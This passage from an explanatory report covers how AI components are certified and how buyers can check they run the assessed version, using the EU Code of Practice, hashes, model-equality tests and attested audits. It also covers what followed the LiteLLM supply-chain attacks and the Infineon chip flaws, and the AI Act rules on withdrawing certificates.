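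To use the first exception, the company needs an earlier model for comparison, which the code calls a safe reference model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the conditions. Either the reference model passed the code's full risk assessment and the AI Office received a report on it, or the model was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The company must also know the model well. The code assumes this for a company's own models, but for another company's model it requires access to everything a full assessment would need, including the weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to doubt that the reference model's risks are acceptable.

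The company then compares the new model with the reference model for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons. The comparison is based on benchmark results and how similar the models' designs are, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The new model's scores must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences. The company must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm, or know of any difference in its abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

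The rule makes most sense for models of different sizes from one family. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it has a good argument that Sonnet is safe too, since the smaller model will usually be less capable.

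The argument is weaker when the reference model qualifies only because of its age, since it may never have had the assessment the code requires. The conditions also seem to allow a chain of reference models. Suppose outside experts evaluate model A, and the company releases model B as similarly safe after completing the rest of the assessment itself. B then appears to qualify as the reference for model C, so small differences could add up without outside experts evaluating any model after A.

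The screening firm can't infer from this status that a new model will rank applicants as the old one did. Two models may be equally unable to help someone build a biological weapon but treat women's applications differently. The firm may not learn which reference model the company used, because the code doesn't require a public summary of the report on a similarly safe model.

### Expiry dates, re-audits and certificates that lapse

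An approval can end on a fixed date, after an announced change, or when one of its assumptions stops being true. The table uses a hypothetical example in which an audit of the screening tool takes 20 days each January.

| What happens during the year | Fixed expiry after a year | Re-audit after announced changes | Certificate that lapses with its assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: the model maker alters its safety filter without telling customers | The next audit may find the effect in January | Nobody orders an audit | Lapses if the monitoring covers something that the filter affects |
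| June: the model maker replaces the model and announces it | The new model goes unaudited until January | The auditor tests the new model in June | Lapses in June |
| September: many applicants begin to write their applications with AI | The next audit finds the effect if it uses recent applications | Nobody orders an audit | Lapses if the certificate assumed otherwise and someone checks |
| Audit work in the year | 20 days | 40 days | Up to 80 days, plus monitoring all year |

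A fixed expiry date is easy to administer and plan for. But it is a poor guide to how long the evidence stays valid, because the model may change before that date or remain the same after it. If the bank downloads a model and keeps the same copy, the model's answers to a fixed set of questions should not drift. An expiry date is still useful in that case because attackers learn new methods, as they do with smart-card chips, and the bank's customers may change.

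Facchini prefers re-audits triggered by events, such as a retirement notice or an announced redirect to another model. Components are then re-audited when the earlier evidence has most clearly gone out of date, but the notice has to be long enough to test the replacement. Many of the application tests in Singapore's pilot took two to four weeks. Together AI promises two to three weeks' notice before it removes a model, and three days before it redirects requests to another one. A product maker could lose the old model before it had finished testing the new one. Companies may also describe a change as minor to avoid the cost of an audit.

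Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and define what counts as a material change. The company would tell the auditor about changes in advance, and automated monitoring would check for others. After a material change, the certificate would carry a warning or a lower status until someone had reviewed it.

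They would check some things more often than others. An auditor might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and rely on continuous monitoring for the hosted model's behaviour. They also accept fixed validity periods as one way to limit a certificate.

The hardest part is deciding how large a change must be to invalidate an approval. Financial auditors have established ways to judge whether an error matters, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus yet on what should trigger a new certification in AI. If the threshold is too sensitive, certificates will lapse for no good reason, and if it is too loose, monitoring will miss real changes.

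Suppose a monitor sends the bank's filter 1,000 new harmless messages a day, and the filter normally blocks 1% of them. If the certificate lapses whenever the filter blocks more than 16 in a day, chance alone will cause nine or ten false alarms a year. Raising the limit to 20 reduces this to about one every two years. The monitor would still very probably detect a doubling of the true rate to 2% within a week. But if the rate rose only to 1.2%, the monitor would take almost three months on average to detect the change, and the filter would meanwhile be blocking a fifth more harmless messages.

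Monitoring can also detect only what someone thought to measure. A certificate for the screening tool might list the model version, the languages and the cut-off score, but not the assumption that people write their own applications. If that assumption stopped being true, monitoring could miss the change.

When a shared component's certificate lapses, every product that relies on it is affected the same day. Brundage and colleagues suggest a temporary lower status. Like the historical status for encryption modules, this would help by letting existing products keep using the component during the review.

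## How can a buyer check that the assessed version is the one in use?

A certificate that lapses when a component changes is useful only if someone can detect the change. The version number is weak evidence, because a supplier can put the label "3.2" on any file. A buyer that has the file can check in minutes whether it is the assessed version, but a buyer that uses a hosted model sees only its answers and needs either statistical tests of those answers or the provider's help.

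### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same digest. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the digest. For example, the letters "b" and "c" differ by one bit in the usual computer encoding, but their SHA-256 digests begin 3e23e816 and 2e7d2c03.

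The laboratory could add the digest of the tested file to its certificate. A bank with a downloaded copy could then compute the digest of its own file and compare the two. If they match, the bank has the file that the laboratory tested. If they differ, the bank can't tell from the digests how much has changed, because correcting a typing error alters the digest as much as retraining the model does.

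A digest also doesn't show who published the file. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can probably replace the digest posted beside it. Publishers therefore add a digital signature, made with a private key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. A model usually consists of many files, so the signing tool first writes a list of them with a hash for each, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Sigstore, a widely used signing framework, keeps a public log of signatures and signers' identities, according to *Sentry* (2025).

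Signing is well established for software libraries. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release in 2021, and that the main registries for Python, JavaScript and Java libraries have adopted it. Practice varies for models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs every model in its own catalogue. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. That figure predates the current standard for signing models.

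### Compressed copies

Many people run models that a third party has compressed. The maker's signature covers only the original file. The third party can sign the compressed copy, but that signature doesn't show that the copy came from the original weights. To check this, a buyer would have to repeat the compression and compare the two files' digests.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Of the 198 with a usable file, none recorded everything a buyer would need to repeat the compression with confidence. The format has no field for the software settings used, and only 19 repositories named the release of the compression program in their descriptions.

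These settings matter because computers round numbers differently. Some multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. This tiny difference can make the compression program choose a different scaling factor, so two honest people can get different files from the same weights.

Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight published compressed model files from four repositories. They matched one using only the published information, and seven, on one common type of processor, after they supplied the rounding setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model. Publishers could therefore make most such files checkable by recording a few more details. In the meantime, a laboratory can avoid the problem by testing the compressed file itself and putting that file's digest on the certificate. Testing the compressed file is also better because compression can make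 a model more biased.

### Component lists

A product maker can ship a list of components, often called a software bill of materials, with its product. CycloneDX, one format for such lists, has a version for AI models. If the list gives a digest for each component, a buyer can compare those digests with the ones on the components' certificates. The list also helps a buyer quickly check whether the product contains a library that attackers have tampered with, as happened to LiteLLM.

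The list is still the seller's own statement. An employer that reaches the screening tool through a website has none of the files, so it can't check their digests. If the screening firm uses a hosted model, it can list only the name the model maker provides.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

A buyer can't check a hosted model by asking it a question and comparing the answer with that of a known copy. Even when both are set to choose the most likely word every time, differences in hardware and software are enough to change the wording. Cai, Shi and colleagues tried this with 100 questions and two models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), and the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of the copies the researchers ran themselves.

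Researchers check whether a service is running the expected model by comparing many answers at once. In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester sends the same 25 or so prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each, and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. To find out whether chance could explain the difference, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and measure the difference again after each shuffle. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the service probably isn't running the same model in the same way.

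In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that matched neither those from the full-precision weights nor those from a common 16-bit version. Co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose services passed, but the team did not share results with any provider before publication.

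In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when accessed through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A bank that buys directly from a model maker is less likely to get a different company's model, but the maker may still change the model without announcing it.

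A cheaper test uses one-word answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number between 1 and 100. Models don't choose randomly, and each has its own pattern of answers that can help identify it. One model answered 42 every time. When the threshold is set to make both error rates equal, the full test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. If 5 of 100 services had swapped the model, the test would flag about 4.6 of them and 6.9 honest ones, so most flags would be false.

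Hidden instructions are a common cause of false reports that a model has been swapped. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts of three lengths to each of five models without changing the weights. Gao and colleagues' test reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, including three where the added prompt was a single space. Wang and colleagues' test instead gives the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. It raised one false alarm in 15 cases and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models.

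The right test depends on what the bank wants to know. If it suspects that a reseller has swapped the model, it should use a test that ignores added instructions. But a new hidden instruction can change how the chat treats customers, and the certificate may assume that there is none. The more sensitive test is useful here because its "false" alarm can reveal such an instruction. The bank can also compare the amount of input text the provider reports with the amount it sent. Wang and colleagues did this for nine services and found that five reported more text than had been sent.

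A provider can still cheat. Cai and colleagues found that if a provider uses a compressed version for only a fifth of requests, the test by Gao and colleagues flags that provider no more often than it flags an honest one. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

If only the maker hosts a model, the bank has no independent copy to compare it with. The bank could instead compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. A laboratory could help by saving several hundred answers from the week of its test and supplying them with the certificate. A later difference would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that the model had been replaced, because, as *CertClaim* (2026) points out, an honest provider's change to how it runs a model can look like a substitution.

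### Audits inside protected hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering its memory. In a process called remote attestation, the chip computes a digest of the software it loads there and signs a report with a key that only the chip holds. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's public records.

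Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to link a test result to the model that customers later reach:

1. The model maker may first compress the model inside the protected area, which records the digests of both versions.
2. The maker sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material. The protected software runs the test and produces a signed report containing the score and the digests of the model and the test, which goes into a public log.
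3. When the maker later serves the model from protected hardware, the software there compares its digest with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that ties it to the audited model and its score.

Their prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors, because the protected hardware they chose did not support graphics chips. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The protected version therefore cost about 48 times as much as normal service. (The paper's figure of 21.7 times compares the two unprotected set-ups.)

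At that price, a single audit is affordable. If the 7,000 requests on the filter's hypothetical certificate took 100 tokens each, the run would cost about $41 and take more than four days on one machine. This method would be too slow for serving customers, because a 200-word answer would take over two minutes.

Newer graphics chips have their own protected mode, which slows models far less. Cai and colleagues found that it reduced total output by under 3% on one such chip handling 64 requests at once, and by about 15% with a single request. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers seven production models on a machine with eight chips, so the method is no longer limited to small models. That study doesn't test whether the protection withstands an attack, and its speed measurements leave out the overhead of attestation.

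### Issuing, reusing and revoking an attested certificate

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a method in which the developer puts its secret program or model weights into auditing software that runs in protected hardware. Outsiders must be able to inspect the auditing software, but not the developer's material. The resulting certificate contains the material's digest, the test settings and the verdict. Programs built from source code, unlike model weights, also need a second certificate that links the source code to the finished program.

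The developer can use the certificate for any number of installations of the same material without anyone repeating the audit. Suppose the model maker serves the model from 50 data centres. Each would run open server software in protected hardware and report the digest of the weights it had loaded, and the bank's software would compare that digest with the certificate.

If someone finds a flaw in the protected hardware, the chip maker withdraws its approval of the affected version. Certificates issued on that version then fail the bank's check, and the developer has to update the hardware and run the audit again. A fault found in the model itself would not invalidate the certificates, so the bank would need another way to learn of it.

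Imamura also warns that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. If each audit draws fresh test messages and a weak filter has a 20% chance of passing each one, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one of ten audits. Buyers should therefore say in advance which test they require. They could also fix the date or the selection of messages, so that the developer can't repeat the audit until the filter passes.

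The hardware has known weaknesses too. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted signing keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge reports. The attack requires physical access, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the machine rather than the developer whose product is being audited.

None of this is routine yet. Imamura's prototype issues certificates only for a Python script that it has checked for errors and security problems. The paper gives no costs, and its language-model example is only a design.

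### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. To prove a test result, the provider would have to supply such a proof for every question in the test and for the scoring.

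The obstacle to using cryptographic proofs is the amount of computation they take. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, though checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. At that rate, proving 7,000 answers would take about a month, even if each needed only one run. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it checks only one path through the network, needs about 3.4 megabytes per proof, and reveals some of the weights.

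Other researchers divide the model into its layers and prove each layer's computation separately. Wang (2026) demonstrates this for 12 layers in *NanoZK* and notes that a full guarantee still requires checking all of them. Checking a random sample takes less computation. Suppose a provider cheats in one of 80 layers on every answer, and the buyer checks eight layers each time, which the provider can't predict. The buyer has a 10% chance of catching the provider on one answer and a 99.5% chance over 50 answers.

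*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports sampled proofs for models with up to 70 billion weights, though the result for the largest model comes from a single run. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a system designed for commercial services. For now, a buyer is much more likely to find a signed file or protected hardware than a proof.

### The right version in the wrong place

At best, all these methods can show that the bank has the version the laboratory tested, or that the laboratory's software produced the reported score. They don't show that the test was any good or that the bank uses the filter as the laboratory assumed.

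| What the bank wants to know about the filter | How it could find out |
|---|---|
| Is this the tested version 3.2? | Compare digests if it holds the file; use attestation if the model maker hosts it |
| Is the threshold still 0.80? | Use attestation, provided the digest covers the settings file |
| Did the filter really block 98% of the harmful requests? | Ask for an audit in protected hardware |
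| Were those requests like the ones its customers send? | Read a sample of them |
| Does the chat translate or shorten messages after the filter has checked them? | Test the finished chat |

In a protected audit, the auditor keeps the test secret so that the model maker can't train the filter to pass it. But this also prevents the bank from answering the fourth question, whether the test suits its customers. The auditor could release a few hundred similar requests that it left out of the test, and the bank could compare those with its customers' messages.

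## What happens when an approved component proves faulty?

Even if a buyer confirms that it has the exact version an assessor approved, the assessor may have missed a fault. Attackers can also use the maker's name to publish a harmful version that no assessor has examined. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used AI library whose maker advertised security certifications.

### The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026

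LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use more than 100 AI models through one interface and track their costs, according to TechInformed. The screening firm might use it to switch between model makers without rewriting its software. Programmers and automated systems install it about 15 to 20 million times a week.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public registry of Python software. These versions sent the attackers passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them.

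LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more plausible because, at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only 68,000 downloads, even if every user had fetched the newest version.

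PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations didn't specify a version and so received the newest one. Product makers that had pinned LiteLLM to an exact version were safe unless they had chosen one of the two bad ones. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service were also unaffected. But a company could be affected without choosing LiteLLM, because other AI libraries install it automatically. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the attackers may have obtained credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

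The attackers probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes three weaknesses that let this happen. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so its release system installed one that attackers had already tampered with. All the steps in the release system shared one environment. That environment held permanent credentials for publishing new versions, which the scanner could read.

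PyPI recommends that users wait, for example three days, before installing a new version of a package, so that others have time to find malware. Users would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Waiting also works less well if everybody does it. According to TechInformed, a researcher at FutureSearch, which says it first reported the malware, found it because a bug in the malicious code crashed a computer. If all users had waited three days, researchers who scan new releases would have had to find it without that crash.

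### What LiteLLM's certificates covered

At the time of the attack, LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 Type 2 report and a certificate for ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Another page also offered a SOC 2 Type 1 report. An earlier version of that page, *Data Privacy and Security* (2025), helps explain why accounts of the case mention different types. In March 2025, the company had the Type 1 report and expected the Type 2 report by 15 April. The page doesn't state the scope of any of these assessments, so readers can't tell which systems the assessors examined.

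The SOC 2 audit may not have covered the release system, in which case its conclusions didn't apply to that system. If it did, a careful auditor might have noticed that a scanner could read the publishing credentials. But SOC 2 doesn't prescribe a fixed list of controls, and a company can get a favourable report without a specific rule about pinning its scanner to a fixed version.

Either way, no assessor had examined the two malicious versions, which the attackers uploaded directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* notes more generally that compliance audits set baseline requirements for policies and don't by themselves stop malware that arrives through another company's software.

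Checking the file itself would have been more useful here. After the attack, LiteLLM compared 20 recent PyPI releases with their source code and published a digest for each. A product maker that accepted only files with known digests would have rejected the malicious versions automatically.

### What is established about Delve

LiteLLM had obtained its certifications with help from Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for such assessments. An anonymous writer had accused Delve of serious misconduct, which Delve publicly denied on 20 March, four days before the malware attack.

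In *Delve*, the writer DeepDelver alleged that the company Delve gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests, and that auditors approved the results without real checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a further allegation that conclusions were written before the observation period had ended, which would defeat the purpose of a Type 2 report.

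Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company doesn't conduct audits or issue compliance reports, and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. It describes the allegedly fabricated evidence as standard templates. In a later reply, Delve accused the writer of inventing claims and choosing screenshots selectively.

Whoever is right, Delve offered its customers free re-audits. It later removed audit firms from its network for substandard work, and one of its founders admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university. This is an admission that something had gone wrong, but not that Delve fabricated evidence.

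None of this shows that LiteLLM's own reports were false or that a better audit would have prevented the attack. But if, as alleged, the auditor didn't do the tests, a buyer that relied on those reports has no evidence about the controls, whether or not the software was ever compromised.

### A new report and a second attack

On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications with Vanta, a competitor of Delve (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*). The company also said it would choose its own independent auditor, according to Digital Today. The new SOC 2 Type 2 report was ready on 8 September. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says this completes the recertification but doesn't name the auditor or mention ISO 27001. LiteLLM's current security page lists only the SOC 2 report, so a buyer that needs the ISO certificate would need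 to ask whether there is one.

Six weeks later, on 21 October, attackers published another malicious version. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing which AI models they could access with stolen cloud credentials.

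The cause was different this time. In May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. The company removed the file but didn't cancel the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack from that key to three stolen access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Requiring approval for each release gives little protection when the attacker can also act as the approver.

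LiteLLM began signing its container images (ready-to-run packages of the software) after the March attack. In October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so a buyer who checked the signature would have found it valid.

The SOC 2 announcement doesn't say which period the auditor examined, but that period probably included part of the time when the exposed key still worked. An auditor could properly sample the accounts of departed employees and never come across a key in an old public file. The second attack alone is therefore not evidence that the favourable report came from a bad audit.

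### Infineon's cryptographic code

A certified component can also contain a fault from the start. Infineon makes security chips for products such as passports, bank cards and laptops, and supplies many of the chips with a library of encryption code. Researchers disclosed one serious flaw in this code in 2017 and another in 2024. Both flawed versions had passed Common Criteria evaluations.

Estonia's national identity cards contained the flaw disclosed in 2017. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs how the warning failed to reach the government in time. In June 2017, an affected Austrian organisation sent a memo to all EU members. The memo named two card products and the company that had put them together, but not Infineon. Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote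 online.

Someone who looked up every certificate linked to the two products in the memo would still have missed Estonia's card, because it used a different certified chip that contained the same library. To find the card, they would have had to know that the fault was in the library and then search for every chip that included it.

The researchers' software, also called sec-certs, links 16 certificates directly to the 2017 flaw and finds another 119 that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 products may not have used the faulty function. Certification bodies don't generally publish why a certificate ended, so an outsider can't tell from the public lists which of these certificates ended because of the flaw and which expired.

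The 2024 flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels, according to NinjaLab, the French security laboratory that found it. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would be about one in 4,600. The evaluations probably weren't independent, because laboratories tend to use similar methods and an evaluation of a composite product reuses much of the work already done on the chip.

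NinjaLab also reports that Infineon already had a corrected library, but to NinjaLab's knowledge it had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. For a time, manufacturers may therefore have had to choose between a certified chip with a known flaw and a corrected chip without a certificate. A buyer whose contract requires a certified component could end up with the flawed chip. The practical danger was limited because an attacker needed expensive equipment and physical access to the device. NinjaLab advised people to keep using affected security keys rather than use none.

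According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's certification body, the BSI, later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software and was still analysing other products. The BSI said that manufacturers tell their own customers about affected products where necessary, and that it had also shared information through the certification bodies' disclosure process. Some products could be updated, but owners of others might have to manage the risk instead.

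A certificate can also remain valid while buyers still have a product with the flaw. *sec-certs* examined 25 official updates to certificates for products found to have a flaw after certification. One update left the vulnerable feature in the product but switched off, and changed the instructions so that it would stay off. Several others relied on the argument that the flaw was outside the certified part of the product, with the reasoning in a document that the public can't see.

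### Links between 5,394 certified products

The same research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic later measured how many certified products depend on one another. For *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues collected the public documents of 5,394 products with Common Criteria certificates. They recorded a link whenever one product's documents mentioned another's certificate number, and found 2,712 links.

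A certificate mentioned in a bank card's documents may belong to the chip inside it or to last year's version of the card. The researchers labelled 400 links by hand to train and test a program that separates links to components from links to earlier versions. They expect it to be right about 90% of the time. They then measured a product's reach by counting the other products that depend on it, directly or through a chain of components.

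An Infineon chip containing the library with the 2017 flaw had 77 other certified products depending on it, more than any other product. The ten products with the most dependents were all chips, and together they affected 196 others.

According to the paper's summary, at least 10% of all certified products rely on about a dozen components. That share seems too high, because 196 is less than 4% of 5,394. In the more detailed results, the 10% refers to smart cards with valid certificates. The ten leading components affected 23% of those cards in November 2023. In most other categories, citations between certified products were rare.

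A link doesn't prove that a fault would spread. To estimate how often it might, the researchers examined 245 links by hand and found that in 170 (69%), the product used the whole component. They left out the largest group of connected products, which had 707 members, because it was too big to check manually.

Old components also stay in use. The study found 14 products whose certificates relied on a component that was already archived when the certificate was issued, in one case for almost three years. After a component is archived, at least one current product still depends on it for more than a year on average. Certification bodies differ in how strictly they apply the 18-month limit on old evaluations. The limit was exceeded in 1% of cases for Dutch certificates, 19% for French ones and 23% for German ones.

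These figures are as of 1 November 2023, and the leading components may have changed since. The group's software collects new certificates every week, so someone could repeat the count. A similar count for AI components would be harder, because AI products have no common set of public certificates that cite each other by number.

### One shared cause and 100 failures

Suppose each of 100 products has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If they fail independently, the expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a year. If the only possible cause of failure is a fault in a component they all share, the expected number is still 1, but there is now a 1% chance each year that all 100 fail together.

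| | 100 separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no product fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

A regulator that looked only at the average would see no difference. The shared component would also seem safer for a long time, because it has a 90% chance of causing no failure in ten years.

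Simultaneous failures usually do more harm than the same number spread over time. If a bank's filter fails, the bank can switch to another supplier's product, but not easily if that product uses the same filter. Repairs also take longer because the affected products must queue for retesting. A laboratory that can retest five products a week would need 20 weeks to retest all 100.

A good argument for sharing is that a shared component may receive much more scrutiny than any single company could pay for. If this lowers the yearly chance of a fault from 1% to 0.2%, the expected number of failures across 100 products falls from 1 to 0.2 a year. Sharing then does less harm overall unless 100 simultaneous failures are more than five times as bad as 100 separate ones. They could be for a filter that protects the customers of 100 banks from the same fraud, but probably aren't for a spelling checker.

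Product makers can also reduce the overlap. In March 2026, pinned versions protected many LiteLLM users by preventing everyone from installing the new release at once. A product maker could also keep the previous version of a component, or a simple fallback from another supplier, ready to use. An old version would not have helped with the Infineon flaw, which was in the code for 14 years.

Poor work by one assessor can also affect many companies. IANS Research notes that if the allegations against Delve are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real tests. If a buyer's ten suppliers all have favourable reports from the same audit firm, the buyer has less independent evidence than it appears to have.

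### Suspension and withdrawal under the AI Act

If an AI system that needs a notified body's certificate in the EU stops meeting the requirements, Article 44 of the AI Act requires the notified body to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the system by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must be able to appeal.

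Suppose two companies sell face recognition systems built on the same face-matching library, each certified by a different notified body. The first company's notified body discovers that a fault in the library causes far too many false matches for older women. It gives the company 60 days to fix the fault, and will suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company misses that deadline. The company then couldn't rely on that certificate to sell more systems.

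Withdrawing the certificate doesn't switch off the systems that customers already have. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The same duty applies to a provider that assessed its own system. National authorities can also intervene, but the provider is the first to judge its own product, and correcting every installed copy may take far longer than withdrawing one certificate.

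Article 45 requires a notified body to inform the national authority that supervises it and the other notified bodies, according to *Article 45 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. It must also give relevant information about negative results to notified bodies that assess the same types of system. Article 45 doesn't require it to inform the makers of other products that contain the same component.

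### When the assessor loses its designation

A notified body can lose the right to issue certificates. Under Article 36, the national authority investigates if it has good reason to think the body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its duties. The authority can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's designation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36 Changes to Notifications* gives the steps that follow.

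The notified body must tell the providers concerned within ten days. The authority works out which certificates are affected and reports to the Commission and the other member states within three months. If the body should never have issued a certificate, the authority must require it to suspend or withdraw that certificate within a reasonable time, which the article doesn't define.

After a notified body's designation is fully withdrawn, its other certificates remain valid for nine months if two conditions are met. The authority in the provider's country must confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Another notified body must also take immediate responsibility for the systems in writing and finish assessing them within 12 months of the withdrawal. The national authority can extend the nine months by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

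The second condition could be hard to meet. If one notified body had certified 80 systems, 80 providers would be looking for a new body in the same weeks, and the other bodies may not have the staff to take them on. A provider could then lose its certificate even though nobody had found anything wrong with its product.

If the authority only suspends or restricts a notified body's designation, the body's certificates can remain valid on easier terms. For example, they can remain valid if the authority confirms within a month that they involve no such risk and sets a timetable for solving the problem. A notified body that plans to close must give providers at least a year's notice.

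These rules would not have applied to LiteLLM's SOC 2 report, because the accountants who issue such reports are not notified bodies. A buyer who doubts a SOC 2 report has to raise the doubt with the supplier or the audit firm, or complain to whoever licenses the accountants.

### Product makers who may never hear

| What happens | Who must be told under Articles 36 and 45 | Who might not hear |
|---|---|---|
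| A notified body withdraws a certificate | The supervising authority and other notified bodies | Other companies that use the same component |
| A notified body loses its designation | The providers it certified, the Commission and other member states | Companies that built on those providers' systems |
| A maker repairs a faulty system before the deadline | Nobody expressly | Everyone else with the old component |
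| A fault appears in a general-purpose model | Nobody, because no notified body certified it | Most companies that use the model |

If the first face recognition company replaces the faulty library within its 60 days, the notified body has no suspension or withdrawal to report. It's unclear whether a fault the company has already fixed counts as a negative result that other notified bodies must be told about, so the second company could keep using the old library with a valid certificate.

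Even if the second company's notified body receives a warning, Article 45 doesn't require it to search its files for products with the same library. The body may not have a list of components to search, and it must keep other companies' information confidential. The Estonian case suggests that a warning can easily fail to reach someone affected if it names a product rather than the faulty part inside it.

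The screening firm and the bank have less access to this exchange because neither has a notified body. If the filter they both use proved faulty, they would depend mainly on the model maker to tell them. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report flaws to a component's maker could help with a security hole, but not with a filter that blocks fraud victims.

A supplier also has a reason to delay a warning, since it may lose customers. Product makers should therefore ask for notice in their contracts, and it should cover more than the withdrawal of a certificate. The bank could require the model maker to tell it within two working days if anyone suspends, withdraws or narrows the filter's certificate, or if the model maker confirms a fault that affects the certified results. The notice should name the faulty part and every version that contains it.

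The bank would still need its own list of which products use which versions, including components inside other components. For Common Criteria products, sec-certs emails subscribers when the data about a certificate changes. A similar public register for AI components could also reach companies the supplier doesn't know about, such as a firm that downloaded a model two years ago.

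## Who is liable when a certificate was wrong?

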